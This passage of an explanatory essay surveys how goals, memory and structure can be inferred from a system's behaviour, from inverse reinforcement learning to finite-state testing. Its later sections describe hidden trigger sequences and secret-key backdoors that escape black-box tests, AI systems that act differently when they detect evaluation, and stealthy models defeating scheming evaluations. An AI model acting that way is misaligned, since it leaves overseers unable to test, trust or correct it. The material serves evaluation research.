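The follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), tests whether a network has learned a particular world model by training it a little more. The researchers repeatedly fit the network to small artificial datasets consistent with that world model and check whether it extends them as the world model would. For example, a network that has learned to predict planetary orbits should extend new data in line with Newton's laws of motion. The networks trained on orbits predicted them well but failed to apply Newton's laws to new tasks. This test requires more than black-box access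 because the researchers have to alter the network.

### Two ways to write a poem

Two language models have done the same task by different processes. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning only if it internally represents a later word before writing it and this representation influences the words that lead up to it. Earlier research had shown that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku planned in this way when writing a poem. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, improvised on the same kind of task, and both models wrote valid poems.

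Gemma planned in some programming tasks and improvised in others, and the researchers found no clear rule for when it did which. Sometimes it planned towards a wrong answer, or had several plans and chose the wrong one, so an observer could not infer from a mistake that it had not planned.

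## Whether behaviour reveals a system's goals

A planner needs a way to rank the predicted outcomes of its actions, so agent structure has a third part, a representation of values. Behaviour depends both on what a system is trying to achieve and on how well it pursues that goal, and an observer sees only the combined result. This can make it hard to infer a system's goals from its behaviour, even though people infer one another's goals this way every day and often agree about them.

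### One policy and many rewards

In reinforcement learning, a designer usually supplies a reward function, which gives each state a number, and a program learns to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding the reward function behind a given policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

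Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result. A policy π is optimal for a list of rewards R if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, P_a contains those for action a, and I is the identity matrix. The discount factor γ is less than 1, so a reward counts for less the later it arrives. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the policy collects from each state. The condition therefore means that taking action a once and then returning to the policy is never an improvement.

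Suppose a mouse in a row of three squares always walks to the right-hand square and stays there. At each step it could instead stay where it is or move one square. If γ is 0.8, the condition reduces to R₃ ≥ R₂ and R₁ ≤ 0.2R₂ + 0.8R₃, where the squares are numbered from the left. Very different rewards satisfy it:

| Left | Middle | Right | What the mouse would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | to be on the right |
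| 0 | 0.9 | 1 | to be on the right, though the middle is nearly as good |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | to be on the right, or failing that on the left |
| −5 | 0 | 0 | only to get away from the left |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | nothing in particular |

If every state has the same reward, every policy is optimal in every environment, so no behaviour can rule out a constant reward.

Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring the reward function that makes the observed actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty for large rewards. This rule excludes the constant reward, but the mouse's behaviour is no evidence for the rule.

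### Choosing the environments

An observer can remove some of the ambiguity by changing the environment. If they block the right-hand square, the mouse in the second row goes to the middle and the mouse in the third row goes to the left.

Amin and Singh give a larger example, in which an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might value only x, or it might also value another square, y, somewhat less. In a new maze, where x is 11 steps away and y is 4, the agent goes to y and stays there. This shows that y has some value to the agent. If the discount factor γ is 0.8, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ (about a fifth) as much per step as x.

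No experiment can distinguish rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 from rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Subtracting 1 from each reward in the first list and dividing by 3 gives the second, so both lists lead to the same choices in every situation. Amin and Singh compare this to measuring money in dollars or cents, and do not count the inability to tell the lists apart as a failure.

They prove that an observer who can build any environment out of a fixed set of states can recover everything else, to any chosen precision:

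1. Put the states in pairs, and let the system either stay in its current state or move to the other one in the pair. Its choices show which it prefers. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same method finds the worst.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying forever and a lottery that leads permanently to either the best state or the worst.
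3. Vary the odds of the lottery until the system switches. If it switches when the chance of the best state is 0.7, its current state is worth 0.7 on a scale from worst to best.

With 16 states, finding the best and worst takes at most eight environments. Seven rounds of lotteries then determine the other rewards to within 0.01, for a total of at most fifteen environments. This total grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

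Few experimenters have this much control. Amin and Singh also ran simulations in which the observer could only add walls to a 10-by-10 grid where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even the best method that used a single maze was off by more than 5 on average for the square whose value it estimated least accurately. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to resolve the ambiguity. It points out that with only one task, the ambiguity remains even if a human works alongside the learner and helps to clear up its uncertainty.

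The method assumes that every choice the system makes is optimal. A wire that always selects "stay" would stay in both states of every pair, which is optimal only if the two states are worth the same. After enough pairings, only a constant reward function fits the wire's choices. The observer could conclude that the wire has no preferences, or that it has some and is very bad at pursuing them.

Amin and Singh's guarantee also excludes systems whose reward is constant. Every behaviour is equally good under a constant reward, so such a system may behave exactly as if it had a particular goal, and the method would then attribute that goal to it. The guarantee therefore assumes that the system has a goal.

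### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

People do not choose optimally, and their mistakes are often systematic. Armstrong argues in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* that we cannot learn both a person's biases and their goals from their behaviour without further assumptions. The proof is in a paper he wrote with Sören Mindermann.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, and p is a planner, which takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill and biases. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works, so watching for longer or in more environments cannot help.

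Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof is to choose the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

A chess player who loses every game illustrates the problem. At least five pairs fit everything the player does:

| Planner | Reward | What the player is like |
|---|---|---|
| chooses moves badly | for winning | wants to win and plays terribly |
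| the same planner with its reward reversed | for losing | wants to lose and plays very well |
| ignores the reward | always zero | wants nothing and moves by fixed rules |
| takes the move with the most immediate reward | 1 for each move the player would make, 0 for the rest | wants to make exactly these moves |
| takes the move with the least immediate reward | −1 for each move the player would make, 0 for the rest | always does what it least wants |

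Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate, because anyone can build them from the policy without learning anything about the player.

Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier theorem to show that, whatever course of action an observer takes on the player's behalf, some reward function makes it at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. The observer cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the player's policy.

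### Why simplicity does not settle it

When many hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference does not pick out the intended pair. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program for the chess player's policy is a million bits long, and that any simple rewriting adds at most 100 bits. Every compatible pair must then be at least 999,900 bits long, because applying its planner to its reward produces the policy. The pair with the zero reward, which assigns the player no goals, needs only the policy and a short wrapper, so it takes at most 1,000,100 bits. No compatible pair can therefore be more than 200 bits shorter than the zero-reward pair.

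The first two pairs in the table are just as hard to tell apart. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back turns one pair into the other, and this adds at most a few bits to the description. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot establish whether the player wants to win or lose.

If an observer gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, even small differences in length matter, since ten bits change the odds by a factor of about a thousand. But which pair is shorter, and by how much, depends on the programming language. One could even invent a language in which the intended pair is written as a single 0. Armstrong and Mindermann's result covers languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign, and within those languages either pair can be slightly shorter.

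They also considered counting running time as well as length, but this does not exclude the pair with the zero reward, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Another suggestion was to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated. That would exclude the three degenerate pairs in the table, but not a mixture that used one of them in half of all positions and another in the rest.

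These arguments show that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the pair most people would accept for a human being is more complicated, mainly because it must specify every bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, an irrelevant number affected what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Views of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even in the same person from one occasion to another. The conjecture is plausible for people but may be false for simple machines. The shortest program that produces the coin planner's bets might well estimate the odds and prefer to win.

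Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise. If people still agree about what others want, they must share assumptions about which goals and mistakes are likely. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. They allow that a few such assumptions might be enough to infer goals.

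The theorem still holds when the observer can choose the environments, because the policy already includes what the system would do in all of them. Amin and Singh avoid the ambiguity by assuming that the planner is perfectly rational, whereas the theorem covers the case where no such assumption is made.

### Utilities that fit "as if"

Some theorems in decision theory derive a person's beliefs and values from their preferences. Leonard Savage proved the best-known one in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). The preferences in his theorem are between acts, and each act gives an outcome for every possible state of the world. Savage's axioms require, among other things, that a person can compare any two acts and that their preferences never form a cycle. They also include the sure-thing principle, which says that if two acts have the same outcome in some states, a person's preference between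 the acts must not depend on what that shared outcome is.

If someone's preferences satisfy all the axioms, exactly one probability assignment and one utility function (apart from the choice of zero and unit) fit them, meaning that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. For example, someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if a fair coin lands heads must give rain a probability above one half.

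Savage's theorem establishes only that the person chooses *as if* they calculated expected utilities. The planner, the fourteen-entry list and the tally all choose this way on the coin bets, but only the planner calculates expected utilities. The theorem also requires preferences between infinitely many acts, many of which nobody could offer, so no record of behaviour can show that a system satisfies the theorem's premises.

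The probabilities are unique only because Savage assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Suppose a person gives rain a probability of 0.2. We could instead assign them a probability of 0.5, multiply their utilities for rainy days by 0.4 and multiply those for dry days by 1.6. Since 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, every expected utility stays the same, so the person would make the same choices.

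In a rival theory by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, even a complete set of preferences can fit several combinations of probability and utility. *Policy Alignment* argues that a robot helping a perfectly rational human does not need to separate the human's probabilities from their utilities, because the human would want it to do the same thing under every such combination.

The economist Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to test whether a finite list of purchases is consistent with maximising a utility function. Suppose that on Monday apples cost £1 and pears £2, and a shopper spends £10 on two apples and four pears. On Tuesday the prices swap, and the shopper spends £10 on four apples and two pears. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost £8. If the shopper always wants more fruit, Monday's purchase implies a preference for Monday's basket, and Tuesday's purchase implies a preference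 for Tuesday's. No utility function that rises with the amount of fruit fits both choices.

Afriat proved that some such utility function fits the data if and only if the purchases contain no contradictory cycle of this kind, however long. Researchers measure how close choices come to consistency with an efficiency index, which is the largest fraction of each budget that can be counted without producing a contradiction. An index of 1 means the choices are fully consistent. The shopper's index is 0.8, because when each £10 budget is counted as £8, neither basket costs less than the other day's budget.

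The test can be very easy to pass. If prices stay the same and only the budget changes, a shopper who spends the whole budget each time passes whatever they buy, even if they choose by rolling dice. The test also depends on the assumption that more is better, since otherwise a constant utility function would fit every list. A low index does not show that the shopper has no goal, because they may have bought the pears for a friend on Monday.

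Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed preferences". Armstrong and Mindermann think this approach is often an acceptable approximation, but point out that people who fail to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

### Kosoy's criterion

Vanessa Kosoy, who does mathematical research on AI alignment, has proposed a way to rule out contrived goals. It forms part of her plan for an AI system that would work out what its user wants. The idea is that a policy probably has a utility function U if U is simple and few random policies would do as well by it. For an observed policy π and random policies π′ drawn from a distribution ξ, she defines

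g(U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π′) ≥ U(π)].

If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as π on U, then g(U) is 10 bits. The weight of U is proportional to 2^(g(U) − K(U)), where K(U) is the length of U's shortest description, so each extra bit in the description halves the weight.

The result depends heavily on how the random policies are drawn. There are 2^14, or 16,384, ways to fill in the coin table. Four of them win as often as the planner, because after HT and TH either bet is equally good. "Win the bets" therefore has a g of 12 bits. The contrived goal "place exactly these fourteen bets" has a higher g, 14 bits, because only one table satisfies it. Over nine flips, the contrived goal's g is 98 bits higher, and its description stays short because it can refer to the tally.

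Kosoy avoids this by making simpler random policies more likely. If a program of ℓ bits produces the policy, the probability of drawing that policy at random is at least about 2^−ℓ. The goal of copying the policy exactly then has a g of at most about ℓ bits. If the program is the shortest one that produces the policy, the goal's description is also about ℓ bits long, so g and the description length cancel.

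Description length alone is still not enough for a limited system, because "try every line of play and choose the best" is a short program that plays perfect chess. One version of the criterion therefore counts computing time and memory as well. Suppose that stating the rules and aim of chess costs 1,000 bits, and that the cheapest way to play as well as some player costs 5,000 once we include computation. "Win at chess" then leads by 4,000 bits, while "make exactly these moves" scores about zero. (These figures are only for illustration.)

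The criterion gives sensible answers for the player who always loses. If the opponents are strong, almost any random policy would lose too, so the record is no evidence that the player wants to lose. But most games between two players who move at random end in a draw, so few random policies would regularly lose to a random mover. If the player does, "lose" gets a high g and "win" gets almost none. The zero reward gets none either, because every policy scores equally well under it.

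This does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because Kosoy adds the assumption that a system does better than chance at what it wants. That excludes a player who wants to win but reliably finds the worst move. The assumption seems reasonable, since neither evolution nor engineers are likely to produce such a player. But it is a claim about how planners are likely to work, and an observer could not have established it from the player's moves.

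The criterion does not always identify a single goal. It may favour a simple means over the real end, such as capturing pieces over winning, because the means is easier to describe and skilled players achieve it unusually often. Two utility functions can also recommend the same policy. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy scores highly enough for two utility functions, the best policy for one would also be nearly optimal for the other. She later thought her formal statement was probably false, though a different version might hold. In addition, no general procedure can calculate the length of a shortest description, so in practice an observer would have to approximate it.

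### Competence without a known goal

The player who regularly loses to random movers must be able to tell good moves from bad ones, whether it wants to lose or wants to win but mistakes bad moves for good ones. An observer can therefore be confident that its moves depend on information about where they lead. The goal-directedness score of MacDermott and colleagues is symmetric in the same way, as the example of the mouse that avoids cheese showed.

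An observer could try to measure competence separately. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that first estimates a system's capabilities in controlled tests, then works out the best it could do on a task with those capabilities. The observer attributes any shortfall to unwillingness. This would distinguish a weak chess player from a strong one who isn't trying, provided that both tried during the first tests, but a player who wanted to appear weak would lose those games too.

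Even if an observer assumes enough to settle on one utility function, that function describes the system's policy, not the mechanism that produces it. The observer would assign the same utility function to a lookup table that made the same moves, so the guaranteed lower bound on this third part of agent structure is still zero.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a case in which knowing the mechanism would help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice can fold or call, and if she calls, she wins the money if her hand is better. She calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand.

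The paper gives a short program for each version of Alice. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both call on this hand, but anyone who read the programs could tell them apart. In practice we could also watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but we would interpret that using the same assumptions we make about everyone else.

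Reading the program works only if its variables mean what their names suggest, so the number labelled as Alice's chance of winning has to be an estimate of that chance. The parts of a brain have no labels, so someone who examined Alice's brain would first have to work out what each part represents.

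## From a finite set of tests to a guarantee

Several results about memory, world models and goals assume that an observer knows how a policy performs across a whole class of environments or goals. Richens and colleagues, for example, require a failure rate that holds for every goal up to a given depth. Anyone who tests a real system gets only a finite list of inputs and responses. That list leaves most of the map from histories to actions unknown, and even the complete map would not determine the system's structure.

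### Moore's experiments on sealed machines

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a machine without opening it. His machines have finitely many internal states. The current state and the input determine the next state, which determines the output.

Moore proved that for any finite experiment on any such machine, some other machine would give the same outputs in that experiment but behave differently outside it. If the longest run in the experiment has N inputs, the other machine can count its inputs, copy the first machine for N steps and then do something else. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use the same reasoning to explain why no finite set of tests can prove that an unknown machine meets a specification.

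A very simple machine can run for a long time before its behaviour changes. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) describes a program that counts down from a number d and performs a forbidden operation at step 2d + 3. If d is 499,999, the operation comes at step 1,000,001, so an examiner who stops after a million steps never sees it. Storing 499,999 takes only 19 bits, so the storage argument against giant lookup tables does not exclude this program. Another program in the paper answers within three steps on every input except one, on which it runs forever.

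Moore also proved a positive result. A single run, if it is long enough, can identify a machine under these conditions:

- The experimenter knows how many states the machine has, and which inputs and outputs are possible.
- For any two of its states, some series of inputs would tell them apart.
- The machine can get from any state to any other.

The first condition leaves finitely many candidates. With four states, two inputs and two outputs, there are 4^8 × 2^4, or about a million, ways to connect the states and assign the outputs. The experimenter can list them all and find inputs on which two of the remaining candidates would respond differently. They can then try those inputs on the machine and cross off every candidate whose response differs from the machine's. The other two conditions ensure that such inputs exist as long as two different machines remain on the list. If the machine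 could not return to earlier states, the first input might blow a fuse, and no later input could show what the machine would have done with the fuse intact.

This procedure shows the experimenter the machine's states and the moves between them, but not how the machine works out each move. A coin planner that remembers only how far heads is ahead has the same diagram of states and moves as the tally.

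It also matters whether the experimenter can restart the machine. Suppose a box has four states, and a lamp that is lit only in state 4. Button P takes states 1 and 3 to state 4, and state 2 to state 1. Button Q takes states 1 and 2 to state 3, and state 3 to state 4. The lamp is off, so the box is in state 1, 2 or 3. Suppose it is in state 1. Pressing P lights the lamp and leaves the box in state 4, as it would have from state 3. Pressing Q keeps the lamp off and leaves the box in state 3, as it would have from state 2. Either way, no later test can tell the experimenter which of the two states the box started in. An experimenter who could restart the box in its original state, or who had a second box in the same state, could try both buttons and work out that it had started in state 1.

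### How the number of tests grows

Vaandrager and Melse consider testers who have a machine's specification, can restart the machine, and want to check that it behaves as specified. One of their examples is a turnstile, which starts locked and blocks anyone who pushes it. A coin unlocks it, and in the usual design a push then lets one person through and locks it again.

The specification has two states, locked and unlocked. If the tester knows that the actual turnstile has no more than two states, three tests are enough, each from a fresh start:

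- Push twice. It should block both pushes.
- Insert two coins and push. It should let one person through.
- Insert a coin and push twice. It should let one person through and then block the next.

Any turnstile with at most two states that passes these tests will behave correctly for every sequence of coins and pushes. A turnstile with a third state could remember a second coin and so let two people through. It would still pass all three tests, because none of them involves inserting two coins and then pushing twice.

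To rule out every faulty turnstile with one extra state, the standard procedure, known as the W-method, needs six tests. Each further state doubles the number:

| Extra states allowed | Tests needed for the turnstile |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 10 | 3,072 |
| 20 | about 3.1 million |

The number doubles because the turnstile has two inputs. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives a general upper bound on the number of tests, proportional to n²kᵉ⁺¹, where n is the number of states in the specification, k is the number of inputs, and e is the number of extra states.

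Testers can rarely justify a small value of e. Vaandrager and Melse point out that one additional yes-or-no variable inside a machine can double its number of states, so a few bytes of unexpected memory would make a complete test impractical. They instead propose assuming that every extra state is within a few inputs of a state the tester already knows how to reach. The six turnstile tests then cover machines with up to five states, provided that each state is at most one input away from the start or from the state after the first coin. The assumption is plausible for ordinary design mistakes, which tend to appear soon after normal use, but less plausible for a system whose unusual behaviour depends on a long and specific history.

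### A combination lock

Moore introduced machines that work like combination locks to illustrate this difficulty. Suppose a policy behaves normally until it receives one particular sequence of 12 symbols, drawn from an alphabet of 10. There are a trillion possible sequences, so a tester who tries a thousand every second would need almost 32 years to try them all.

The lock needs only 13 states: one for each number of correct symbols entered so far, from zero to eleven, and one for after it opens. Storing the sequence takes about 40 bits. A thirteenth symbol would add one state and multiply the number of possible sequences by ten.

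Using earlier results to choose the next sequence does not help, because every wrong sequence produces the same normal behaviour. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves a general version of this for a trigger hidden at random. If each input has a chance ε of being a trigger, then m inputs have at most an mε chance of including one, however the tester chooses them. A million attempts at the 12-symbol lock therefore have at most a one-in-a-million chance of opening it.

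The policy might do anything once the lock opens. If it has always given the same output, it might begin to plan, and if it has been planning, it might switch to fixed responses. Someone who tested it for a year could accurately describe everything it did and still fail to predict either change.

### What random tests support

A tester who does not need certainty can run far fewer tests. Suppose the tester draws 300 situations independently and at random, and the policy behaves as required in all of them. A policy with a true failure rate of p would pass all 300 tests with probability (1 − p)^300, which is about 0.049 for p = 1%. The tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

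For n tests, setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula to surgeons who have never seen a certain complication. If nobody has suffered it in 300 operations, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 100. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* makes the same point about side effects that do not appear in drug trials. It also notes that the formula gives an upper limit, which can make a rare side effect look more common than it is.

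The same arithmetic makes very low failure rates hard to establish. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) says that engineers typically have to show that a failure that could cause severe harm has a probability of around one in a billion. This would take about three billion tests without a failure, or 95 years at one test per second. The review adds that in conventional safety-critical engineering, no known method reaches this standard through black-box testing alone.

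The 300 tests also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one question would be much weaker evidence, since a policy that handles one of them will probably handle the rest.

Even then, the 1% limit applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the tests. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests rarely include snow, and a customer who lives where it snows almost all the time. If one test drive in a thousand is snowy, there is a 74% chance that 300 test drives include no snow. If they include none, a car that always fails in snow and a car that never does produce the same record. The customer's failure rate would be close to 100% with one car and close to zero with the other, so no analysis of the record can give a good estimate for both.

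The combination lock is a more extreme case. A tester who tries 300 random sequences of 12 symbols will almost certainly see nothing unusual and conclude that the failure rate is below 1%. This conclusion is correct, since the true rate for random sequences is one in a trillion. But someone who knows the sequence can make the policy fail every time.

### Averages and worst cases

Random tests measure a policy's average failure rate, whereas the failure rate in the theorem of Richens and colleagues is the worst case over goals. Their environment with 2,000 probabilities has 102,000 lamp-style goals, 51 for each probability. The goals for any 20 of the probabilities make up one per cent of the total. A policy could therefore contain no information about those 20 and still do perfectly on the other 99 per cent of goals. Its average failure rate over all the goals would be at most 0.01, but its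 worst-case failure rate could be 1.

A tester who wants to make a claim about every goal has to test every goal. Suppose a policy can be given 1,000 different goals and passes every test. After 300 tests spread at random over the goals, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the policy's average failure rate is below about 1%. To say with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1% on every goal, the tester needs about 990 clean tests of each, or nearly a million in all. Each goal needs more than 300 tests because a bad policy has 1,000 chances to pass by luck.

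This is feasible for a short list of goals, such as the n goals that the proof by Richens and colleagues uses to recover one probability. It is not feasible for a claim about all goals of a given depth, because the number of goals grows at least exponentially with the depth. For such large classes, a theorem that needs only a low average failure rate, like the one in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, better fits the evidence a tester can collect, but its conclusion also holds only on average.

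### Why lower bounds are easier than upper bounds

The three turnstile tests prove that the turnstile has at least two states. It blocks a push at the start and allows one after a coin, so something inside it must have changed. The proof requires only that the turnstile starts in the same state each time, that it does not act at random and that nobody is secretly operating it. No number of tests can prove that it has at most two states, because a turnstile with a hidden counter could pass them all.

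A similar argument bounds the memory of a system that may act at random. In the eight-symbol task, a system with seven memory states has at most a 7/8 chance of being right, so its chance of being right 23 times in a row is at most (7/8)^23, or about 0.046. Therefore, 23 correct answers in a row to randomly chosen symbols show, with 95% confidence, that the system has at least eight memory states, or 3 bits of memory.

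The tester can reach this conclusion without assuming anything about untested inputs, because it concerns only what the system contained during the tests. Even if some sequence of 12 symbols would make the system forget everything, the system still had eight states while it was giving the right answers.

Researchers want to know a system's structure partly so that they can predict its behaviour on untested inputs, as *Behavior versus structure* explains. But a proof that the system has a certain structure may depend on the system performing well on untested inputs, which makes the reasoning circular. The bound on memory avoids this problem because it requires only a finite number of successes. There is no comparable result for planning, since a simple rule such as the coin tally can succeed as often as a planner.

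An upper bound is a claim about everything the system might do, so a tester has to rule out every explanation for a failure other than inability, including that the system had no opportunity to show what it can do. Google DeepMind had argued that one of its models was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while deceiving the people who oversee it. According to *Lessons from External Review*, part of the argument concerned the model's awareness of its own situation. DeepMind's researchers had divided this awareness into knowing facts about language models, using those facts to achieve something, and seeking out new information, but they did not argue that their tests covered all three. A model could do badly on tests of its factual knowledge and still be good at seeking out new information.

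A system may also fail a test because it has no motive to pass. A rat that has just eaten may wander past the food at the end of a maze even though it knows the way. Testers can try to supply a motive by making the rat hungry, but this requires knowing what the rat wants. With an unfamiliar system, they would first have to infer its goals from its behaviour.

Finally, the system may respond differently because it is being tested. The review points out that a model that becomes good enough at stealth will defeat the tests designed to detect it. A poor score on those tests could therefore mean that the model has either very little stealth or a great deal.

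### Systems that respond to being tested

According to research cited in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), some AI systems change their behaviour when they detect signs that they are being evaluated. The paper formally defines a system as evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal that carries information about whether a test is under way. The signal could be an imperfect one, such as a phrasing typical of test questions or the absence of the spelling mistakes that real users make.

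A system can meet the definition without intending to deceive. A system may have overfitted to its tests, or it may use the signal to pursue one objective during tests and another elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro points out that test results alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

If a system behaves differently only when the signs of a test are absent, and every test contains those signs, then no number of tests can reveal the difference. Each random attempt at the combination lock, by contrast, has a small chance of opening it, so more attempts help, if slowly.

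Santos-Grueiro proves that in this situation, the results can only narrow the hypotheses about the system to a set whose members would all have produced the same results. The proof assumes that the system is flexible enough to behave well in tests and differently elsewhere, so it does not apply to a thermostat, for example. Santos-Grueiro also stresses that tests can still find faults and measure how the system behaves under the tested conditions.

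Testers could try to remove the signal by drawing their tests from real use, for example by scoring a random sample of the requests a system has already handled. If the sample is fair and the testers can recognise a failure, the 3/n limit applies to real use. They would still learn little about rare events, and they would find failures only after they had happened.

Srivastava describes a case where even a very resourceful tester would fail. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone with a secret key could trigger different behaviour on every input in real use, while a tester without the key would have almost no chance of telling the system from a safe one in any practical amount of time. Somebody has to design the trigger, so the result proves that such systems are possible but isn't evidence that ordinary systems are like this.

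### Facts that would restore a guarantee

A limit on the number of states makes a complete test possible, as in Moore's result, but the limit has to come from something other than the tests, such as the device's hardware. If a device's only changeable memory is 64 bits, it has at most 2^64 states, or about 18 quintillion. This limit is valid but far too large to be useful. Vaandrager and Melse assume that extra states lie close to familiar ones, which allows for far more states with the same tests, but this assumption also needs some support from outside the tests.

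Knowledge of how a system was produced can support a probable bound. Suppose a factory fits a 12-symbol lock to one policy in every thousand, and one of its policies passes 300 tests with random sequences. A locked policy would almost certainly pass them too, so the probability that this one has a lock is still about one in a thousand. If the factory changes its process so that only one policy in a billion has a lock, the probability falls to one in a billion before anyone runs a test. For faults like this, nearly all the assurance comes from knowledge of the process.

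This kind of knowledge is harder to get for systems that learn, because their designers do not choose every response. A training record may show that nobody deliberately rewarded a special response to some sequence, but the system could have acquired one by accident. The record is still useful, for instance for checking whether the test questions were in the training data. If they were, the system's success on them is much weaker evidence of what it can do elsewhere.

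Seeing part of a system's inside can help an observer more than a very large number of tests, even if the observer understands little of what is there. Suppose a technician opens the turnstile and finds that its only memory is a latch with two positions. The technician does not need to know how the rest of the mechanism works. The turnstile can have only two states, so the three tests are enough to guarantee its behaviour.

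With a neural network, an observer might instead train a probe to detect when some hidden condition is active. Srivastava calculates how many samples this takes. Let γ be the quality of the probe, which is its accuracy when the condition is present plus its accuracy when it is absent, minus 1. To estimate the average harm in real use, on a scale from 0 to 1, to within r and with at most a probability η of missing that target, it is enough to have

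m ≥ (18 / (γ²r²)) · ln(12/η)

samples. A probe that is right 90% of the time in both cases has a γ of 0.8. For r = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the formula gives about 15,000 samples. A probe that guesses at random has a γ of zero, and no number of samples is enough.

The probe's advantage over black-box testing is that the number of samples it needs does not depend on how rare the hidden condition was in earlier tests. However, the observer needs inputs from real use, and with those one could often just count the failures. The probe is therefore most useful when failures are dangerous or slow to appear. The observer also has to know how accurate the probe is, which requires examples in which the hidden condition was definitely active, and nobody would have these if the condition had never been active.
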